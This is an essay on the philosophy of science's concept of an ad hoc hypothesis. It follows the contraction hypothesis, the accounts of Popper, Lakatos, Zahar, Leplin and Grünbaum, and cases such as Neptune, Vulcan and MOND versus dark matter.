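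Kennedy and Thorndike's result alone cannot force a defender to slow the clocks, because a different change in the lengths would also explain it. The 1887 result fixes only the ratio between the contractions of the two arms. If the arm across the motion shrinks by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²) and the arm along it by the square of that factor, the light's round trips take 2L2/c and 2L1/c respectively, and neither time depends on v. These repairs may seem to be getting out of hand, and that feeling is a large part of what "ad hoc" expresses, but each repair has a definite meaning and a further experiment could count against it.

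### The exchange of 1959

In the 1934 German edition of his book, Popper wrote that the contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment. Two years earlier, Kennedy and Thorndike had published an experiment that falsified it. The English translation appeared in 1959, and that year Grünbaum pointed out the mistake in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. According to Giovanelli, Grünbaum argued that the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment would disprove the contraction hypothesis unless one added the slowing of clocks. He also showed that the theory with both contraction and clock slowing accounts for the optical experiments that support special relativity, including the Ives–Stilwell experiment on light from fast-moving atoms, which came a few years after Kennedy and Thorndike's.

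Popper's reply appeared in the same issue. In a footnote added to *Falsifiability*, he concedes that he made a mistake but maintains that the hypothesis is less testable than special relativity and may therefore illustrate degrees of ad hocness. Schindler adds that Popper also considered special relativity ad hoc to some degree.

Popper's retreat is hard to assess because it requires a way to compare how testable the two theories are. The contraction theory with ordinary clocks implies that Kennedy and Thorndike's fringes will move, and special relativity implies that they won't, so neither theory has all the consequences of the other. Grünbaum later based his proof about content on this obstacle. If we add the slowing of clocks, the two theories agree about all three optical experiments, so the difference in testability has to come from somewhere else. A defender of Popper might say that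 Einstein's principle covers every kind of physical process, whereas ether theorists needed further modifications to explain why electrical experiments also failed to detect the Earth's motion. That difference is real, but it concerns how much each theory explains without help, which we can't express just by counting testable consequences.

*Independent Testability* presents a dilemma for Grünbaum's side of the exchange. Either practical difficulties prevent the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment from testing Fresnel's theory without the contraction, or, if we ignore those difficulties, the experiment becomes a version of Michelson and Morley's and is too similar to count as an independent test.

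The algebra partly supports the objection. Without the contraction, the difference between the travel times along unequal arms also changes with speed. For small speeds the change is proportional to 2L1 − L2, as against L1 − L2 with the contraction, so the old theory already predicted a larger fringe shift. The Earth also turns any instrument fixed to it, so the old theory predicts a shift of the Michelson–Morley kind during the day as well. If an independent test must be one for which the original theory made no prediction, the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment is a poor example.

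Contrary to Popper's charge, the contraction hypothesis had falsifiable consequences beyond restoring agreement with the data. Combined with the assumption that clocks are unaffected by motion, it predicted a shift in the 1932 experiment, although nobody had found one in 1887. Worrall also thinks it is wrong to cite the contraction as a hypothesis without new content, and credits Grünbaum with showing this.

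Grünbaum took another reason for defending the hypothesis from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In 1925 Reichenbach objected to the contrast, common in textbooks, between Lorentz's contraction as an excuse and Einstein's as a natural consequence of his theory. He said that these are different contractions. In Einstein's theory, a rod is shorter for an observer it is moving past than for one moving with it, because the two observers disagree about which events happen at the same time. But the Michelson–Morley instrument is at rest relative to the people reading it. He concluded that the null result shows that the arm is shorter than classical physics implies even for an observer moving with it. Einstein's theory and Lorentz's agree about that, and Reichenbach thought both needed a theory of matter to explain it.

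If Reichenbach is right, the defect in Lorentz's hypothesis cannot be that it makes the arm shorter than classical physics allows. The philosopher Moritz Schlick disagreed with Reichenbach's reading. He thought Einstein's theory was better because it had fewer redundant parts, and in particular it had no special contraction produced by molecules.

### What the physicists disliked

Schindler collects complaints about the contraction hypothesis from several people close to the work. Michelson had at first been keen to save the ether, but said that the hypothesis seemed "rather artificial". Lorentz expected it to look far-fetched at first. In 1904, after criticism from Poincaré, he admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new experimental result was somewhat artificial. Einstein wrote in 1915 that using hypotheses contrived ad hoc to deal with the negative experiments was highly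 unsatisfactory.

None of these remarks mentions a lack of testable consequences. Holton, who studied the episode in detail, found that physicists had no real interest in the hypothesis's independent predictions and that nobody urged testing them to decide whether to accept it. The history of the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment fits his finding. Kennedy suggested it 17 years after Einstein's first paper on relativity, and he and Thorndike carried it out to learn about time.

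Smid cites Holton for the stronger claim that no scientist of the period seems to have thought more evidence would make the hypothesis less ad hoc. The record does not quite settle this, because the independent evidence went against the hypothesis and we cannot know what physicists would have said if it had been favorable. The case is therefore strong evidence against the view that ad hoc hypotheses lack testable consequences, but much weaker evidence against the view that they lack independent support, since the contraction hypothesis never had any.

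The remarks also make different complaints. When Lorentz conceded that his procedure was artificial, he meant the habit of adding one hypothesis after another, which is not a fault that a single hypothesis can have. Michelson's word applies to the contraction by itself. Among those quoted so far, only Einstein used the expression "ad hoc". He may well have been right, but he was not neutral, since he had published a rival theory ten years earlier.

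### Lorentz's argument from molecular forces

Lorentz's defence of the hypothesis is better evidence of what he thought the charge was. In 1895 he tried to show why a body should contract.

1. The shape of a solid body depends on the forces between its molecules. At rest, the molecules sit where attraction and repulsion balance.
2. Electric forces act through the ether, and Lorentz's theory implied that motion through the ether alters them in a definite way.
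3. Suppose that the molecular forces also act through the ether, and that motion alters them in the same way.
4. When the body moves, its molecules then balance at new positions, closer together in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). The body settles into the shortened shape by itself.

Lorentz concluded that there was no theoretical objection to the contraction, but admitted that there was no reason to make the assumption in the third step, on which everything else depends.

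In a 1915 letter to Einstein, Lorentz wrote that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed the molecular argument more. He added that he had thought of the molecular forces only after he had thought of the contraction. So he believed that a reason could weaken the charge of being ad hoc even if it came later, and he did not offer a new experiment instead. Schindler reports that Einstein's reply didn't mention the issue. Leplin noticed that as early as 1895 Lorentz seems to have separated the question of whether experiments could ever test the contraction from whether it was ad hoc. He also found two textbooks, one from 1924 and one from 1969, that seem to suggest that the molecular argument made the hypothesis less ad hoc.

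The argument was weak. According to the historian of physics Michel Janssen, it made the contraction plausible but did not derive it. The first step also has a problem, because electric forces alone cannot hold a collection of charges in stable balance. If molecular forces behave just as electric ones do, it is hard to see what keeps the body together at rest. A sympathetic reader can reply that physicists in 1895 knew very little about molecular forces, and that it was reasonable to guess that two kinds of force acting through one medium would respond to motion in a similar way. That makes the third step a sensible conjecture, but not a result of the theory.

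Lorentz's 1904 theory was much more general. In Janssen's account, it applies the contraction to any arrangement of matter that produces an electromagnetic field, and implies among other things that a body's mass depends on its speed, which physicists could test. For this reason many philosophers call only the 1895 version ad hoc. Einstein may have done the same, since his criticism need not extend to the later theory.

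Janssen agrees that the mature theory is not ad hoc by any criterion he considers, but finds a different fault with it. Lorentz kept the ether and ordinary matter strictly separate. The equations for electric and magnetic fields have a property now called Lorentz invariance, which means that they keep the same form for observers moving steadily relative to one another. To explain why experiments never reveal motion through the ether, Lorentz had to suppose that the laws governing matter have this property too. His theory does not explain why the laws for two separate things should share it. Einstein's theory explains the agreement by requiring all physical laws to be Lorentz invariant.

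Poincaré had a similar worry about theories of this kind in 1906. He would not accept formulas that merely stood side by side and agreed by "some happy coincidence", and wanted them to penetrate one another. Janssen distinguishes this fault from ad hocness. Schindler thinks the two are the same, since Lorentz had already admitted in 1895 that he had no reason to extend the behaviour of electric forces to matter, and this lack of a reason may be what Einstein and the others disliked from the start.

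## Lakatos and Zahar: three senses of ad hoc

Popper had looked for testable consequences of the contraction hypothesis, while Lorentz was troubled that he had no reason to assume it. Imre Lakatos thought that critics had been using "ad hoc" for several such faults, and he distinguished three of them in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Zahar restated the distinctions in *Why Did Einstein's Programme Supersede Lorentz's?* (1973), and his wording sometimes leads to different verdicts.

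### Research programmes

Lakatos thought we should appraise research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories with a common hard core, the claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, and when a prediction fails, supporters change something in the belt. The core corresponds to T and the belt to A.

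A programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for developing the belt. Newton's work on the planets is Lakatos's main example. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving around a fixed, point-like Sun. This contradicted his third law, because the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets attract one another. In Lakatos's reconstruction, Newton made the early changes because he knew that each model was false and roughly what should replace it, not because a prediction had failed.

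### The definitions

Lakatos numbered the senses, and Votsis quotes Zahar's versions of them.

- **Ad hoc₁:** the change yields no new predictions. Lakatos applies the term to theories that "did not predict any novel facts". Zahar applies it to a theory with "no novel consequences as compared with its predecessor".
- **Ad hoc₂:** nobody has confirmed any of the new predictions. Lakatos's theories "predicted novel facts but completely failed". Zahar requires only that none of the novel predictions "have been actually 'verified'".
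- **Ad hoc₃:** the change does not follow from the programme's plan. Lakatos reserves this sense for hypotheses that are neither ad hoc₁ nor ad hoc₂ but are still unsatisfactory because they are arbitrary patches. For Zahar, it is enough that the change "does not accord with the spirit of the heuristic of the programme".

Zahar's senses, unlike Lakatos's, can therefore overlap. The wording of ad hoc₂ matters more, because an untested prediction is unverified but has not failed. Lakatos blurs this distinction by adding that none of the excess content "got corroborated", which is also true of an untested theory. Lakatos and Zahar also disagreed about what makes a fact novel, and Zahar's answer depends on the problems the scientist was trying to solve.

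Lakatos's example of ad hoc₁ is Galileo's theory that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that the existing theories allowed. His example of ad hoc₂ is Bohr, Kramers and Slater's 1924 theory of radiation, which made new predictions, but experiments refuted them all.

As an example of an ad hoc₃ hypothesis, he cites Max Planck's 1900 formula for the radiation from hot bodies. It fitted the measurements and even corrected some of them, but it did not belong to any research programme. Planck called it a law disclosed by a lucky intuition, and began looking for its physical meaning the same day. That search led to quantum theory, so an ad hoc₃ hypothesis may be valuable.

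The third sense also helps with the conjunction problem, which Lakatos called the tacking paradox. He admitted that, by his definitions, adding unrelated hypotheses to a theory could count as progress. To exclude this, he needed additions to be connected to the theory by more than the word "and". The programme's plan supplies that connection. For example, a plan for explaining lightning by the anger of Zeus does not lead to the law of free fall.

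### Passing one sense and failing another

The test cases come out as follows, if an unconfirmed prediction counts against a hypothesis whether or not anyone has tested it.

| Hypothesis | Ad hoc₁ | Ad hoc₂ | Ad hoc₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune, summer of 1846 | no | yes | no |
| Neptune, after Galle's observation | no | no | no |
| Vulcan, when Le Verrier proposed it | no | yes | no |
| Vulcan, after the failed searches | no | yes | no |
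| Contraction hypothesis, 1904 | no | yes | disputed |

The hypotheses of Neptune and Vulcan both suited Newton's programme. Planets disturb one another under that programme, so an unexplained disturbance is a reason to look for another planet. None of the three senses therefore separates the two hypotheses before anyone has searched. If astronomers accepted the reported sightings of Vulcan, that hypothesis would even have stopped being ad hoc₂ for a while.

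On Lakatos's narrower wording, neither planet hypothesis was ad hoc₂ when first proposed, because no prediction had failed. The Vulcan hypothesis became ad hoc₂ when the searches for the planet failed. Lakatos's wording fits Airy's confidence in 1846 better than Zahar's does.

The contraction hypothesis was not ad hoc₁, because FitzGerald's version was testable. According to Lakatos's essay, experiments by Trouton, Rayleigh and Brace soon refuted it, which made it ad hoc₂. Lakatos thought physicists originally called it ad hoc in this second sense, meaning that it had no independent evidence, and that people took the term to mean untestable only later, under Popper's influence. He therefore rejected Popper's reply to Grünbaum that the hypothesis was merely less testable than Einstein's theory. One cannot rank hypotheses on a single scale of ad hocness if the term covers different faults.

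His evidence for what physicists meant is thin, since he cites only a 1904 remark by Joseph Larmor. But the experiments count against Holton's claim that nobody was interested in the hypothesis's independent predictions. Lakatos adds that by 1904 Edward Morley and Dayton Miller were testing whether the contraction varied between materials. Perhaps they only wanted to know whether it was real, and would have kept calling it artificial if it was.

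It is less clear whether the hypothesis was ad hoc₃. Lakatos calls Lorentz's proposal a "creative shift" in Fresnel's programme, his term for a revision of the plan. If supporters may revise the plan as well as the belt, they can make a hypothesis fit by rewriting the plan afterwards. Lorentz thought of the contraction before the molecular forces, so anyone applying this sense has to decide how much of the plan existed before the contraction hypothesis.

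### Progressive and degenerating shifts

Lakatos called the step from one theory in a series to the next a problemshift. A series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts something that earlier knowledge made improbable or impossible. It is also empirically progressive if scientists confirm some of these predictions. He called a series progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise.

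Lakatos wanted every step in a research programme to bring new predictions, but he required only occasional successes. A single ad hoc₂ hypothesis is therefore no reason to abandon a programme. He also thought that scientists need not decide at once which part of the system is to blame for an anomaly. They could try replacing any part, and he favoured whichever replacement brought confirmed new content.

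Each new theory must also have at least as much content as the unrefuted part of the old one. This lets a new theory drop the consequences that observers have shown to be false, which seems to avoid Grünbaum's proof. But if "as much content" means having all the same consequences, the condition fails for Neptune in the summer of 1846. The new system contradicted the old claim that there was no eighth planet, which nobody had refuted before Galle looked for the planet.

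Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom shows how a programme degenerates. Bohr explained light as the result of electrons jumping between orbits, and for about a decade he and others extended the theory very successfully. Then its formula for the light from two-atom molecules disagreed with measurements. Bohr's followers replaced the term m² with m(m + 1), which fitted the measurements, but they had no independent reason for the change. Similar repairs multiplied until wave mechanics, a rival programme, replaced Bohr's theory and explained the later repairs.

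Lakatos set no deadline for a programme to succeed. He noted that the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of particles, lagged behind its rival for decades, until Einstein and Smoluchowski used it in 1905 to explain Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Astronomers accepted Mercury's motion as an anomaly 85 years before they accepted it as a refutation of Newton's theory. Lakatos concluded that scientists should shelter a young programme from a powerful rival for a while, as long as it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. He thought a degenerating programme may recover, but that scientists have an objective reason to abandon it when a rival explains its successes and has more power to predict new facts.

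It may even take time to tell whether a theory makes new predictions. Lakatos at first said that logical analysis could settle this instantly, but he reconsidered because of Bohr's explanation of the hydrogen spectrum. Johann Balmer had already found a formula for the spectral lines, and Bohr derived it as a statement about the energies of an electron in different orbits. Lakatos thought that this result at first looked like a reinterpretation of a known fact, and came to count as a new fact as Bohr's programme succeeded.

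Supporters of a theory can therefore always answer the charge of ad hocness by asking for more time. Critics can say that the programme is degenerating and point to the repairs that make it so, but Lakatos gives them no rule for when its supporters should abandon it. He avoided Popper's haste in condemning theories, but in doing so he removed most of the charge's practical force.

### Does independent support make the difference?

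Many philosophers use something close to ad hoc₂ as their whole account, holding that a hypothesis is ad hoc when the only evidence for it is the anomaly that prompted it. There are counterexamples to both the necessity and the sufficiency of this condition.

Some hypotheses seem to gain support from new evidence yet remain ad hoc. When fossils threatened the belief in a recent creation, a believer could reply that God had placed them in the rocks, perhaps to test our faith. Philosophers call this the Gosse dodge, after the Victorian naturalist Philip Henry Gosse. Schindler, following the philosopher Eric Barnes, notes that the claim can cover all fossils, including those that nobody has found yet. Each new fossil then agrees with the claim and was not part of the original problem, but nobody would say that such discoveries make the claim less ad hoc.

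A parapsychologist can do the same. Suppose she claims that some people can read hidden cards, and explains their failures in front of sceptics by saying that sceptics disturb the ability. Each further failure in front of a sceptic fits her explanation, but we would also expect these failures if nobody could read hidden cards.

The Neptune hypothesis is a counterexample in the other direction. For some months its only support was the motion of Uranus, yet Leplin pointed out in 1982 that there is no sign astronomers thought it ad hoc. If they were right, a lack of independent support is not enough to make a hypothesis ad hoc. Schindler adds that philosophers then can't use Galle's discovery to show how support removes the charge of being ad hoc, because there was no such charge. The astronomers' silence is only moderate evidence, though, because critics had little time to complain. Adams and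 Le Verrier made their proposals in 1845 and 1846, and Galle found the planet in September 1846.

Defenders of the account can reply that the new support must differ in kind from the old. Lakatos makes a similar point about someone who knows that one swan is white and infers that all swans are. Finding other white swans is more of the same and does not count as progress. It is difficult, however, to say when two observations differ in kind. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts*, proposes that a fact, for this purpose, is a lawlike relation between two measurable quantities. A second fossil or another failed session with the cards would then be another instance of a known fact.

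Carrier also requires that the additional fact be an anomaly for the rival theory or lie outside its scope. Without this condition, the Gosse dodge could still avoid being classed as ad hoc. A believer could claim that God made the rocks look exactly as they would if the Earth were very old. This claim accounts for the order of the fossils, the ages of the rocks and everything else geologists find, so it has many kinds of support. But geology already explains all of these facts, so under Carrier's condition none of them counts in the believer's favour.

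The parapsychologist could also meet the stricter demand, at least in principle. Sceptics could watch some sessions through a hidden camera, with the same precautions against cheating in every session. If scores dropped only when a sceptic was watching, she would have evidence that a lack of psychic ability would not explain. This seems right, because the demand excludes her current evidence without ruling out her hypothesis in advance.

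The reply works less well in other cases. The discovery of the Higgs particle was evidence of a different kind from the particle masses that the Higgs mechanism was meant to explain, but most physicists did not think that the old criticisms had been unfounded. And a stricter standard for support can't help with the Neptune hypothesis, which had no support when it was proposed. For that case, one could use Lakatos's narrower wording, by which a hypothesis is ad hoc₂ only after its predictions fail. But then the contraction hypothesis would not have been ad hoc₂ in 1895 either, when Lorentz already expected people to find it far-fetched.

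### Dark matter or a different law of gravity

Stars and gas far from the centre of a spiral galaxy move faster than Newton's law predicts from the matter that astronomers can see. Most physicists keep the accepted theory of gravity and conclude that about 85 per cent of all matter is unseen dark matter. Astronomers made the same kind of repair when they proposed Neptune. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed instead to change the law of gravity where accelerations are very small. His theory is called modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND.

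MOND introduces a constant acceleration, a₀, of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. Its main result follows in four steps.

1. At a distance r from the centre of a galaxy whose visible mass is M, Newton's law gives an acceleration a_N = GM/r².
2. Where a_N is far smaller than a₀, MOND replaces it with √(a_N·a₀), which equals √(GMa₀)/r.
3. A star that moves in a circle at speed v has an acceleration of v²/r.
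4. Equating the two gives v⁴ = GMa₀, and r has dropped out.

The speed therefore stays the same at any large distance, as astronomers observe. Milgrom built the theory to give this result, but the formula also ties the speed to the visible mass in the same way for every galaxy. Duerr and Wolf, in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, count this among MOND's successes. Another is that each bump in the distribution of a galaxy's light has a matching bump in its speeds, which is surprising if most of the mass is dark. Though critical of MOND, they accept that it predicts the behaviour of galaxies better than the standard model of cosmology.

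MOND is therefore neither ad hoc₁ nor ad hoc₂. Dark matter isn't ad hoc₁ either, because it should bend light and leave traces in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Whether it is ad hoc₂ depends on what counts as independent support. All attempts to detect it other than through its gravity have failed so far. But bent light and the microwave background involve different measurable relations than the motions of galaxies do, so by Carrier's standard dark matter seems to have support of a different kind.

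The two sides disagree mainly about the programme's plan. The astrophysicist David Merritt applied Lakatos's criteria and concluded that MOND is progressive and that physicists should abandon the standard model for it. Duerr and Wolf reply that MOND barely qualifies as a research programme. They argue that it offers an acceleration scale but hardly any guidance about what to do next, and that physicists extended it to agree with relativity by trial and error. One such extension, TeVeS, conflicts with observation.

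Milgrom offers a guiding principle. At very low accelerations, his equations keep their form if one multiplies all distances and times by the same number. Duerr and Wolf object that this symmetry appears only at low accelerations, that the motions of galaxies suggested it, and that it has not yet led to a satisfactory theory. The last objection is less serious by Lakatos's standards, since he thought that a new programme may take a very long time to produce genuinely new facts. But he was this lenient only towards young programmes that were progressive, and Duerr and Wolf deny that MOND is.

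The plan behind dark matter has a better record, but it led Le Verrier to both Neptune, which exists, and Vulcan, which does not. Because dark matter follows from this plan, it is not ad hoc₃, though that gives little indication of whether it exists. Duerr and Wolf themselves complain that Merritt asks too much of Lakatos, who declined to give advice about which programme has the better prospects.

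## Leplin and Grünbaum: what scientists mean by ad hoc

Lakatos gave "ad hoc" three senses, but Jarrett Leplin thought that scientists shared a single concept, which philosophers had missed. In *The Concept of an Ad Hoc Hypothesis* (1975), he tried to identify it from scientific practice, with the contraction hypothesis as a central case. He complained of philosophers' "strange fixation on testability" and, as Smid reports, joked that their refinements of Popper's definition had come to resemble a degenerating research programme, with many ad hoc additions of its own.

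Popper was proposing a rule for scientists to adopt, so he could accept some mismatch with how they use the term "ad hoc". Leplin claimed to be describing a concept scientists already had, so his account can fail just because they call something ad hoc that doesn't meet his conditions.

### The five conditions

Suppose that defenders of T replace A with A' because of E. According to Leplin, A' is ad hoc if and only if it meets all five of these conditions:

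1. Experimental anomaly: E conflicts with T as it stood, but not with T once A' is part of it.
2. Justification: E is evidence for A', but (a) there is no other evidence for A', (b) A' has no applications apart from E, and (c) A' has no independent theoretical support.
3. Tentativeness: there are not sufficient grounds for holding that A' is true, nor for holding that it is false.
4. Consistency: A' is consistent with accepted theory and with the essential claims of T.
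5. Non-fundamentality: T faces other problems besides E, and there is good reason to think that they are connected with it. The connection is that (a) together they indicate that T is non-fundamental, (b) nobody can solve any of them satisfactorily without removing this defect, and (c) a satisfactory solution to one must contribute to solving the others.

A hypothesis that fails any one condition is not ad hoc, though it may be bad in some other way. The anomaly condition excludes hypotheses that don't rescue a theory from an anomaly. For example, astronomers explain the redshift of a galaxy's light by the galaxy's speed, for which they have little evidence beyond the redshift. Smid uses this example, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, against the view that a hypothesis is ad hoc whenever it lacks independent support. The example doesn't count against Leplin's account, because the redshift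 was not an anomaly that the speed was meant to explain away.

The justification condition excludes hypotheses with another source of support, even if that support is only a theoretical argument. The tentativeness condition excludes hypotheses that scientists have already established or refuted. The consistency condition excludes changes to the core theory itself. Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, credits Leplin with this restriction and illustrates it with an astronomer who accepts Ptolemy's theory that the Sun goes round the Earth. Critics can call her change ad hoc if she adds an epicycle, but not if she puts the Sun at the centre, because she has then given up Ptolemy's theory.

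### Connected problems

The Neptune hypothesis came close to meeting the first four conditions in the summer of 1846. It removed an anomaly, its only evidence was the path of Uranus, nobody knew whether it was true, and it left Newton's laws unchanged. Yet Leplin denied that it was ad hoc, so his account relies largely on the condition of non-fundamentality to exclude it.

Calling a theory non-fundamental means, roughly, judging that it lacks something basic that no change of auxiliary hypothesis will supply. Scientists can make this judgement before they know what is missing. Suppose that damp appears in three upstairs rooms whenever it rains. The owner has good reason to suspect the roof, even before she inspects it. If someone explains the damp in one bedroom by a spilt glass of water, he may be right, but his explanation doesn't account for the damp in the other two rooms, as a correct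 one probably would.

Leplin's condition is therefore directly relevant to Duhem's problem. Unlike a single failed prediction, several failures that seem to have a common source are evidence against T, so they give us reason to distrust any repair that treats one of them separately. Leplin's condition meets the epistemic demand better than Popper's test does because it explains why someone should doubt an ad hoc hypothesis, not merely find it uninformative.

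A drawback of the test is that applying it requires a list of T's other problems and a reason to connect them, as well as T, E and A'. A hypothesis can therefore become ad hoc without changing, because T has run into more trouble elsewhere. In 1846 the motion of Uranus did not belong to any group of problems that cast doubt on Newton's theory. Going by the usual accounts, the motion of Mercury did not either when Le Verrier proposed Vulcan. Einstein later showed that Newton's theory was not fundamental, but the condition depends on the reasons people had at the time. Leplin's account therefore seems to imply that neither the Neptune hypothesis nor the Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc. Scott agrees about both, whereas Gershman says that the Vulcan hypothesis was ad hoc.

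### The contraction hypothesis

FitzGerald and Lorentz's hypothesis easily meets the conditions of anomaly and consistency, because it removed the conflict with Michelson and Morley's result and kept the ether at rest. It also meets the justification condition if one discounts Lorentz's argument from molecular forces. Lorentz believed that this argument weakened the charge that the hypothesis was ad hoc, which supports Leplin's decision to count theoretical as well as experimental support.

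Non-fundamentality requires problems other than the fringes. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity begins with one. When a magnet and a loop of wire move relative to each other, the same current flows in the wire whichever of the two is moving. But physicists explained the current one way if the magnet moved through the ether and another way if the wire did. Einstein concluded from this, and from the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, that the idea of absolute rest corresponds to nothing in nature. The contraction of Michelson's apparatus doesn't help solve the problem of the magnet, so by Leplin's condition it was not a satisfactory solution to the problem of the fringes either.

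The dates don't fit Leplin's account well, however. In 1895, when Lorentz already expected people to find the hypothesis far-fetched, it is less clear that they had good reason to connect these problems. Poincaré's criticism of 1900, and Lorentz's later concession to it, suggest that a pattern had become visible. But by 1904, if Lakatos was right, experiments had refuted the simple contraction hypothesis, so it no longer met the tentativeness condition. It may therefore have met all five conditions only briefly, yet Einstein was still complaining about it in 1915. Leplin could reply that Einstein was criticising the way physicists had originally dealt with the negative experiments. That is a natural reading of the remark, but then the hypothesis has to be judged as of the time it was proposed, when the connection between the problems was least clear.

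The Higgs mechanism divides the conditions differently. Besides the particle masses that physicists have to put in by hand, Schindler lists several other complaints:

- Physics has no other known fundamental scalar particle (one without spin).
- In other cases where a symmetry of nature breaks, some process produces the break, but here the theory simply stipulates it.
- The mass of the Higgs particle depends on an unexplained adjustment between two quantities, precise to 34 orders of magnitude.

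Simon Friederich and colleagues report that many regard the last complaint as the most severe argument against taking the Higgs field to be fundamental. That judgement concerns the field, not the whole standard model, but it is very close to what Leplin had in mind, because the problems come as a group and physicists hoped that a deeper theory would remove more than one of them. But the hypothesis has had independent evidence since experimenters found the particle, and it is no longer tentative. If Schindler is right that it is still ad hoc, justification and tentativeness are not necessary conditions, while non-fundamentality fits the case fairly well.

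### Grünbaum's types

Adolf Grünbaum criticised Leplin's account in a 1976 article that also gave his own. He distinguished types of ad hocness, and Votsis reports that he noticed the similarity between his type (c) and Zahar's ad hoc₁, which concerns a lack of new predictions. Schindler summarises Grünbaum's conclusion as allowing less extreme cases, in which an ad hoc hypothesis has independent consequences, but at the time of the charge either nobody has gathered evidence for them or tests have shown them to be false.

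Applying this classification requires less information than applying Leplin's conditions. One needs to know what follows from A' and what experimenters had found by a given date, but not whether the theory's problems share a source. The Neptune hypothesis had untested consequences in the summer of 1846 and confirmed ones by October. Kennedy and Thorndike's result showed that a consequence of the contraction hypothesis was false, assuming that motion does not affect clocks.

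Grünbaum and Leplin disagree most plainly about refuted hypotheses. Grünbaum holds that a hypothesis can be ad hoc even if its independent consequences have turned out false, while Leplin holds that it can't, since there are now sufficient grounds for rejecting it. Grünbaum's view fits better with the way people have continued to call the contraction hypothesis ad hoc. Leplin's has the advantage of separating the complaint that a hypothesis is ad hoc from the complaint that it is false, because someone who knows it is false hardly needs to add that it is ad hoc.

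Grünbaum also denied that "ad hoc" is always a reproach. He accepted that some uses of the term are derogatory, and he described the undesirable feature of some ad hoc hypotheses as their being "artificial, contrived or arbitrary". He could thus call the Neptune hypothesis ad hoc before Galle's observation without criticizing Adams and Le Verrier, and the astronomers' silence would be no objection. But then his types mostly record the state of the evidence. Some of these hypotheses are objectionable because they are arbitrary, and a list of tested and untested consequences does not tell us which ones are.

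Scott rejects the neutral use of "ad hoc". She holds that scientists use the term only as a reproach, and that philosophers who apply it to nearly every repair prompted by an anomaly risk making it meaningless. She cites Leplin's 1982 paper, which discusses this risk. Her argument is a good objection to the choice of word, but Grünbaum could rename his types and keep every distinction he made.

### One concept or several

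Votsis thinks that Leplin was looking for a shared meaning of "ad hoc" that doesn't exist, because the people who use the term disagree about it. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober reserve it for bad revisions, Grünbaum does not, and Popper sometimes condemned ad hoc explanations and sometimes warned against excluding all of them. Scientists' usage is no more uniform, according to Holton, who collected the words they used. They called the ad hoc hypotheses they accepted "reasonable", "natural" or "elegant", and the ones they rejected "unnecessary" or "ugly".

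Holton's list is weaker evidence than it looks. It records how scientists described hypotheses that Holton himself classes as ad hoc, which doesn't show that those scientists would have called the same hypothesis both ad hoc and elegant. They may have called a hypothesis "natural" because they thought the charge didn't apply. People can also share a concept and disagree about cases, as when two people mean the same thing by "cruel" but disagree about whether a punishment was cruel.

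Smid argues that "ad hoc" has a single meaning, with tests linguists use to detect ambiguity. "Jane and Anna got credit from the bank for their work" sounds wrong if the bank gave Jane a loan and someone praised Anna, because "credit" would need two meanings at once. There is no such problem in saying that Jane and Anna gave ad hoc solutions, Jane to a paradox and Anna to an experimental anomaly. It is also a contradiction to say that the contraction hypothesis was and was not an ad hoc solution, which it would not have to be if the term had separate meanings.

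The tests count against the idea that Lakatos's three senses are three dictionary meanings. But "unfair" passes them too, even though a referee's bias, a rigged lottery and a broken agreement are unfair for quite different reasons. "Ad hoc" could likewise have one broad meaning, such as "unreasonably tailored to a problem", and apply on several grounds. But Leplin also needs scientists to agree on his five grounds, which Smid himself rejects.

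Schindler and Scott both claim to respect scientific usage, but they disagree about the constant in Planck's radiation formula, which shows how hard it is to settle the matter by consulting practice. Schindler cites Planck's hypothesis as an ad hoc hypothesis about something real. Scott says it doesn't seem ad hoc at all, since Planck had no choice about the constant if his formula was to agree with an earlier law that was accurate at some wavelengths. J. C. Hunt's *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2012) reviews the definitions of Popper, Leplin and Holton and concludes that the term is unhelpful.

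### Anomalies that stand alone

Even if there is one concept of ad hocness, non-fundamentality may not be part of it. Schindler objects that a theory may, at some point in its history, face no problem except E, and that Leplin's account then can't apply. He also sees little reason to assume in advance that whenever scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc, a more unified theory could connect E with other phenomena. Smid raises the same objection with the bread of Pont-Saint-Esprit and the Church–Fitch paradox, an argument that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known. Neither has an obvious group of related problems, but people find some solutions to each ad hoc.

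The exemption for the village's bread fails two of Leplin's conditions for being ad hoc. The theory of bread faces no second problem, and the exemption isn't tentative, because everyone agrees that this bread did not nourish. Leplin could answer that no scientific community ever debated the theory, so the example is evidence of philosophers' reactions and not of the concept he was trying to recover. That is fair, but the exemption seems so obviously ad hoc that one would expect scientists to agree.

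Scott describes a historical case in which a critic seems to have needed only one problem to fault a hypothesis. In the 1660s Franciscus Linus, who denied that a vacuum could exist, had to explain the apparently empty space above the mercury in an upturned glass tube. He proposed that an invisible material, the funiculus, filled the space and held the mercury up. Robert Boyle objected that Linus had invented it only to avoid admitting a vacuum. Boyle didn't use the term "ad hoc", and Linus's theory had trouble with other observations on the weight and spring of air, so Leplin might argue that the case fits his account. But Boyle's objection does not depend on those other observations.

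A better reply is that Leplin requires only "good reason to hold" that the problems are connected. Scientists needn't prove the connection or have a unified theory available, so Schindler's second objection assumes a stricter requirement than Leplin's. Schindler's first objection remains. If there are no other problems, there is nothing to connect with E, and Leplin would have to say that the hypothesis is arbitrary or unsupported but not ad hoc. Given his 1982 argument, he might welcome that result, since a term that covers every poor repair is of little use. But he was supposed to be reporting what scientists mean, and he can't exclude isolated cases just because the concept would be tidier without them.

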